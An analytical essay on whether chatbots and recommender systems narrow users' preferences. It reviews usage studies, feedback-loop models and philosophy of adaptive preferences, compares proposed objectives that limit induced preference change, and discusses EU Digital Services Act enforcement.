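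*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people, covering up to three years. It found that participants used ChatGPT for an increasingly diverse set of topics and had more conversations about health.

The two groups of users differed considerably. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT and lost interest. ChatGPT also became much more capable in those three years, so people could bring it problems that earlier versions couldn't handle. Copilot's new users may have tried several things and kept the ones that worked. Hicke and Tomlinson's quarters contain equal numbers of active days, so the number of conversations can vary between quarters. If each of a person's conversations is equally likely to involve any of nine kinds of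 task, going from ten conversations to seven lowers the expected number of kinds from 6.2 to 5.1, a fall of 19% with no change in what the person wants.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, 2026) separated the wording of requests from their content in about 140,000 conversations. Users typically settled on a few ways of asking within a handful of conversations, then used them for a much wider variety of tasks. When they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began experimenting again. The wording of a person's prompts can therefore become repetitive while their goals stay varied, and a measure based on the full text of the prompts would mix the two.

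Chatbots also increasingly propose what to do next. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This may show growing influence, but longer conversations would also raise the share, because they give users more chances to follow a suggestion. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges overall. If that chance were the same in every exchange, a user would have a 33% chance of following at least one suggestion in a conversation with two exchanges, and a 70% chance in a conversation with six. Following a suggestion may also have little to do with the user's tastes, as when someone accepts an offer to turn a list into a table.

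### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues propose that chatbots and their users could lose diversity together through a feedback loop. A model learns what people believe and repeats it to them. Users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next model learns from their increased confidence.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI gives people's reported beliefs a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's a weight of λ₂. The group becomes permanently stuck on a wrong answer if

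(N − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4, so early errors grow faster than new observations can correct them. With both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, and everyone eventually learns the truth. The people in this model never realize that the AI is repeating their own opinions back to them. The model also describes beliefs about a fact, not preferences.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 language-model agents discussing contentious questions from Reddit. The agents consulted an "authority", played by the same language model, which summarised the group's beliefs. Their views converged near one end of the scale on every question. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the hypothesis more than it tests it.

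Qiu and colleagues drew their real-world evidence from WildChat, a public collection of conversations on a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. The version they used contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if the smallest branch containing each pair is the whole tree, and 0.5 if it has a thousand concepts. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

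Among these concepts, diversity fell over time for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed on the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. By their main measure, diversity turned downwards each time. To check that this wasn't only a change in who was using the site, they compared the same people, the most active 1% of users, before and after the switches. All six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

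The dates are weak evidence for a feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. If it were better at programming and worse at discussing religion, people might bring it different questions, and the trend would change even without a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

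WildChat is also an unusual sample. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resembled the heaviest users of Copilot, and that many of its conversations were automated requests sent in bulk. Qiu and colleagues removed the automated requests they could identify. Karnam and colleagues report that nearly 95% of users in a later, larger release of WildChat had only one conversation, so most users' data can't show the effect of repeated use of the site.

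Even a reliable fall in this measure would be a change only in what people as a group type into a chatbot. If users started taking their questions about religion to friends instead, diversity would fall even though nobody's values had become simpler.

### A model of growing reliance

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, model a broader decline. Their model tracks human cognitive ability (H), the quality of shared data (Q) and the capability of AI models (M). The degree to which people hand their thinking over to AI is u, from 0 to 1. Leaving out outside help such as education, the equations used in the simulation are

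change in H = a(1 − u) − buH

change in Q = cH − dαuM

change in M = eQ − fαβuM

The other letters are positive constants. People gain ability by thinking for themselves and lose it by relying on AI. Able people improve the data, while AI-generated text degrades it. Good data improve the models, and training on AI-generated text makes them worse.

Wu and colleagues describe three outcomes. With little reliance, all three quantities grow. With moderate reliance and some outside correction, they settle at an acceptable level. Above a critical level of reliance, they say, the good state becomes unstable, and people and models shift to a poor, low-diversity one.

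The equations don't seem to contain such a tipping point. For any fixed reliance u above zero, they have exactly one equilibrium, and it is stable. Human ability settles at a(1 − u)/(bu). If a and b are equal, that is 4 when u is 0.2, 1.5 at 0.4, 0.67 at 0.6 and 0.25 at 0.8. The decline is steep but smooth, and reducing reliance would reverse it. The published threshold is the level of reliance at which the slope of the data quality curve changes most. The first equation also omits M, so the models' quality has no effect on people unless someone changes u by hand.

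The only evidence for the model is a simple simulation with parameters chosen to produce each outcome. Wu and colleagues present the model as a conceptual framework, not a validated account of human thinking. Diversity isn't one of its three variables, and they infer the loss of diversity from the decline in those variables.

They make a testable prediction, that people who depend more on AI will write less varied text. Testing it would require samples that people wrote without AI, since otherwise researchers would partly be measuring the AI's vocabulary. Less varied text would not by itself show that people's preferences had become simpler, because people can describe the same preferences in plainer words.

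## When simpler preferences are a harm, and proposals to limit induced change

Even if researchers showed that a recommender had simplified someone's preferences, that person would not necessarily be worse off. People regularly simplify their own wants, often gladly.

### What a person might lose

People whose preferences become simpler may have fewer sources of satisfaction. Suppose any given pleasure is unavailable one day in five, because the concert has sold out or the series has ended. Someone who enjoys only one thing goes without on 20% of days, while someone who enjoys three unrelated things goes without on 0.8%. This is a reason to value broad tastes but not intricate ones, because a jazz listener who only wants one saxophonist's records from before 1965 will run out of music long before someone who follows the charts.

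Losing the ability to revise one's aims seems more serious. Nguyen stopped chasing climbing grades because he came to dread his climbing days. Someone who cared only about grades would have seen no reason to stop as long as their grades kept rising. This argument applies to goals more than to tastes, since someone who likes only chart hits can still ask whether music deserves so much of their time.

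Simple preferences may also make people easier to control. An outsider needs fewer observations to learn simple preferences than complex ones, and whoever supplies the one thing a person wants has a lot of power over them. But wanting only one thing can also make someone hard to influence. For example, a promotion won't tempt a person who cares only about finishing their novel.

Much simplification looks harmless. Someone who has tried many kinds of film may settle on the few they enjoy. Expertise can also shorten a rule. A wine buyer who used to weigh grape, region, vintage and price may learn that the producer's name predicts the rest, and check only that. The buyer still enjoys the wine as much and spends less time in the shop. (Expertise can lengthen a rule too, as when a listener learns to tell bebop from hard bop.) A person who eats the same breakfast every day has more attention left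 for decisions they care about.

Simpler tastes seem much less worrying than simpler goals, and a loss seems less worrying if the person could still reverse it. How the change came about may also matter.

### Sour grapes

Asking someone whether a change has harmed them may not give a reliable answer, because the change may have altered the standard they use to judge it. In this invented example, a listener rates a month of music before and after a change of taste.

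| | Month of jazz | Month of chart hits |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by the old taste | 8 | 2 |
| Rated by the new taste | 1 | 9 |

A listener whose taste has shifted from jazz to chart hits considers the change a great success and sincerely reports being happier than ever, but would have considered it a disaster before their taste changed.

Philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's wants are satisfied, but only because they shrank to fit what was available. Elster argued that we therefore can't judge a society just by how well it satisfies people's wants. He contrasted the fox's change, which happens without the fox noticing, with character planning, in which people deliberately shape what they want.

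Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. If someone comes to prefer the city only because they live there, moving back to the country should reverse the preference, whereas a preference based on experience of both should survive the move. Similarly, a change in preferences that lasts after someone stops using a recommender is better evidence that their tastes have really changed, but it may also be less harmful, because lasting changes can come from learning. Ingrained habit can also make a change last, so persistence alone doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

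Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water and did not consider their situation bad until a government programme told them otherwise. Nussbaum concluded that we need a standard that doesn't depend on people's current preferences, and proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do. One is to reflect critically on how to plan one's life, which is close to the ability to revise one's aims. But the list sets a minimum, and a listener who has drifted from jazz to chart music is still well above it. Nussbaum also accepted that some adaptation is healthy, as when children stop wishing they could fly.

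Like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, users of recommenders may not notice their tastes changing. Unlike the fox, they can still get what they used to like, since anyone with a streaming account can search for the jazz they used to play. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that adapted preferences can be rational to pursue if the person endorses them on reflection. By that standard, it would be rational for someone content with chart music to keep listening to it, unless the process that changed their taste also changed what they endorse.

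### Preferences about preferences

Several proposals try to stop AI systems from changing people in the wrong way. Two hypothetical cases help test them. If a jazz listener starts following the charts instead, their taste becomes simpler. If they drop jazz for an equally intricate taste in folk music, it changes without losing complexity. A proposal meant to prevent simplification should treat these cases differently.

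*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* proposes judging a shift by what people want their preferences to be. A person can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. One of its two writers, Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. That writer would welcome a recommender that brought this about, but a rule penalising any shift not on a list of safe ones might penalise this one too.

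People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues accept learning and deliberate self-development but object to subliminal influence and induced addiction. They cite an argument that unconscious influence undermines people's autonomy by keeping them from correctly understanding why they want what they want. Elster similarly distinguishes the fox, who unconsciously stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, from the character planner, who deliberately shapes his own desires.

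Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict its effect on someone could ask permission first, much as film classification warns people about what they are about to see. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. A user could then say that a few evenings of 1970s musicals were an anomaly and not a new taste.

This approach would distinguish the two imaginary changes only if the listener had a view about complexity, such as wanting to keep enjoying demanding music. Most people have probably never thought about it. One advantage of the approach is that it leaves alone anyone who wants simpler tastes. But asking permission works poorly against gradual change, because no single song turns a jazz listener into a chart follower. Before each song, the listener could accurately be told that its effect would be negligible.

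Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences, and then change their preferences with their approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable, and don't know how easy this would be. A system could guard against this by recording people's wishes at the start and holding to them, but then it would ignore any later change of mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food, and someone has to decide which instruction the assistant should follow.

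### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues describe a person by a reward function that can change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. They compare eight objectives for the AI, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | What the system tries to maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment's reward, judged by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
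| Final | All rewards, judged by the person's last preferences | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | All rewards, judged by the person's first preferences | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | All rewards, judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that course |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, if preferences change only as they would have without the system | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
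| Myopic | The next reward only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | All rewards, judged by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that no possible version of the person would rate below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The ratings of jazz and chart hits above show how these objectives work. Suppose a listener acquires a taste for either kind of music after a month of it, and that someone with the old taste, left alone, would go on playing jazz. Over ten months, jazz scores a total of 80 under the real-time objective. Chart hits score 2 in the first month and 9 in each of the other nine, for a total of 83, so the system switches the listener to chart hits. It does the same under the final objective, because a listener with the new taste would rate ten months of hits at 90. Under five other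 objectives, the listener stays with jazz. Under the privileged objective, the result depends on which taste the designer chose.

If the listener instead starts out liking chart hits but could learn to love jazz, the same five objectives keep them on chart hits. These objectives stop a simple taste from becoming richer just as they stop an intricate one from becoming simpler. Real-time and final reward favour whichever taste gives the highest rating when satisfied. Here they also favour chart hits, but only because the happiest chart follower gives a 9 and the happiest jazz listener an 8. If those ratings were swapped, both objectives would turn chart followers into jazz lovers.

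Serving people's initial preferences can change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves only this initial preference encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal for avoiding harm to any version of a person. Its first requirement is that, for every preference θ the person could come to have,

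expected reward under the system, judged by θ ≥ expected reward under inaction, judged by θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for any possible self θ without making another worse off. This permits influence that every possible self would welcome, such as good teaching, but a single objection is enough to block a change. If one possible self prefers jazz and another prefers chart hits, the first would veto any chart hits and the second any extra jazz.

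Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either privilege inaction or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They also observe that changing the story behind an example, but not its mathematics, can make the same influence seem desirable. In the jazz example, the table of ratings doesn't show which taste is more intricate. A designer could include a measure of complexity in an objective, but would then be making the kind of judgement that the privileged objective requires.

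### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* takes a middle course, on the view that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. It would let an AI system change people's preferences, within limits. Its measure of influence is

Δ(t) = d(average preference at time t with the system, average preference at time t under a baseline)

where d is a measure of distance. The averages are over the different ways a person's preferences might develop. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. The system must keep Δ(t) below a cap at every step, and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps within a budget.

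Suppose a listener's preference would stay at 80% jazz and 20% pop without the recommender. The distance in the table is the sum of the absolute changes in each share from those values. If the recommender leads the listener to drop pop, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

| What the recommender does | Average preference (jazz, pop) | Distance from the baseline | Effective number of genres |
|---|---|---|---|
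| Leaves the preference alone | 80%, 20% | 0 | 1.65 |
| Leads the listener to drop pop | 100%, 0% | 0.4 | 1 |
| Broadens the taste | 60%, 40% | 0.4 | 1.96 |
| Reverses the shares | 20%, 80% | 1.2 | 1.65 |
| Produces a pure jazz fan with probability 0.8, or a pure pop fan with probability 0.2 | 80%, 20% | 0 | 1 |

A cap of 0.5 rules out only the reversal, which leaves the listener's taste exactly as broad as before. Dropping pop and broadening the taste count as equally large changes. The last row is the most troubling because the listener is certain to end up with a single genre, yet the measured influence is zero. The formula averages the possible preferences before measuring the distance, so opposite changes cancel out. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would at least show that something had changed.

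The cap's formula limits how far a preference can be from the baseline, although the paper presents the cap as a limit on speed. A preference could therefore move by 0.4 overnight. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. If each step is a month and the budget is 2, a single shift of 0.4 uses up the budget in five months, and the system would then have to return the listener to the baseline.

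A limit on simplification could take a different form:

average complexity with the system ≥ average complexity under the baseline − tolerance

If complexity is the effective number of genres and the tolerance is 0.3, this rules out the second and last rows and allows the others. It would also stop a system from helping people settle into simple tastes they are happy with. The number of genres measures only the breadth of someone's tastes, and their intricacy is much harder to estimate.

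*Constructive Alignment* proposes four other constraints, and two of them could make simplification more likely. One limits conflict between layers of preference, such as short-term wants and long-term values. A person with only one aim has no such conflict, so value capture could count as an improvement. The other requires that people endorse the overall course of events when they look back on it, and the contented chart follower would endorse it.

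The constraint that comes closest to protecting complexity requires a system to preserve people's options, and their flexibility in what they value and believe, when the system is uncertain what they want. The paper gives no formula for this. The constraint would also protect people less as the system became more confident about what they want, and it is easier to be confident about simple preferences.

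The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already heading towards something harmful, such as addiction. The baseline is also a poor guide when a person's tastes would narrow without the system, because staying close to it would mean letting them narrow.

### Variety in the feed

All these proposals require a system to estimate what people want. Constraints on the feed itself avoid this. The best-known method comes from search engines. Carbonell and Goldstein's *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (1998) fills a list one item at a time, each time choosing the item with the highest

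λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the list already contains a crime drama. Another crime drama with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.63 − 0.24 = 0.39. A documentary with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.49 − 0.03 = 0.46, so it goes next.

Steck's *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018) instead proposes matching the mix of recommendations to the person's history. If 70% of the films someone has watched are romances and 30% are action films, about seven of the next ten recommendations should be romances and three should be action films. This stops a recommender from dropping a minority interest, which is one way that feeds narrow. But if the person's viewing shifts to 90% romance, the target shifts too, even if the recommender caused the change. A fixed minimum, such as three genres in every ten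 items, wouldn't change with the person's viewing.

As the mathematical models showed, a varied feed doesn't always keep tastes varied. Requiring variety across genres may also protect the wrong kind of variety. A feed of chart hits from four genres would satisfy a genre constraint, while a feed of carefully chosen jazz would violate it. The constraint could even encourage the change in the jazz listener that it was supposed to prevent. A better rule would vary the attributes that matter to each person, for instance by offering the jazz listener unfamiliar performers on a favourite label. But the recommender would first have to learn those attributes, whereas a genre constraint doesn't require knowing what people want.

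### The Digital Services Act

European law gives people a way to leave personalised feeds. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling" (Council of the EU, 2022). Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. For Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands, the alternative is a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, according to the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2026).

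That group has done much of the enforcing. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the group's lawsuit against Meta, whose apps returned people to the profiled feed every time they opened them. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to make users' choice of feed permanent and easier to find. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, charged at €100,000 a day. Meta introduced the changes in January 2026, for Dutch users only, and by May had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

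Enforcement of this rule is at an earlier stage elsewhere. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) alleges that YouTube breaks the same rules, and the European Commission cites the requirement in its investigation of the shopping site Shein. Fabbri noted that, as of July 2026, the Commission had still not explained in detail how platforms should design these controls.

A feed without profiling breaks the loop between a person's clicks and what they see next, but only for people who choose it, and Fabbri asks whether they will. It may also be no more varied, since someone who follows ten similar accounts will get a narrow feed in chronological order. Amazon argued in court that without profiling it would have to promote better-known sellers, and that the rule would harm its customers. The EU's General Court (CJEU, 2025) replied that customers who dislike the alternative can switch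 back. It described the rule's purpose as letting people choose, to some extent, what information they see. The rule therefore provides no way to detect whether preferences have become less complex, or to distinguish that from a change in their direction.

The Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, and the European Commission has used this duty against repetitive feeds. In a preliminary finding in November 2026, it objected that the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). It is concerned about how endless videos on subjects such as sadness or body image affect mental health. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok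 violate its digital rules*). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and the Commission has not made a final decision.

These changes would help people whose feeds are narrower than their preferences. They would help people whose preferences had already narrowed less, because those people would explicitly ask for more of the same.

The Act may be more useful for detecting simplification than for preventing it. It lets approved researchers request platforms' data to study the risks it covers. This data could include records of what people were shown, which outside researchers usually lack. Simpler preferences are not among the listed risks, so researchers would have to connect them to one that is, such as harm to mental well-being. Platforms must also offer an unprofiled feed, which researchers could use as a baseline. They could ask a random half of a group of volunteers to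 use it for a year, then offer all of them the same choices.
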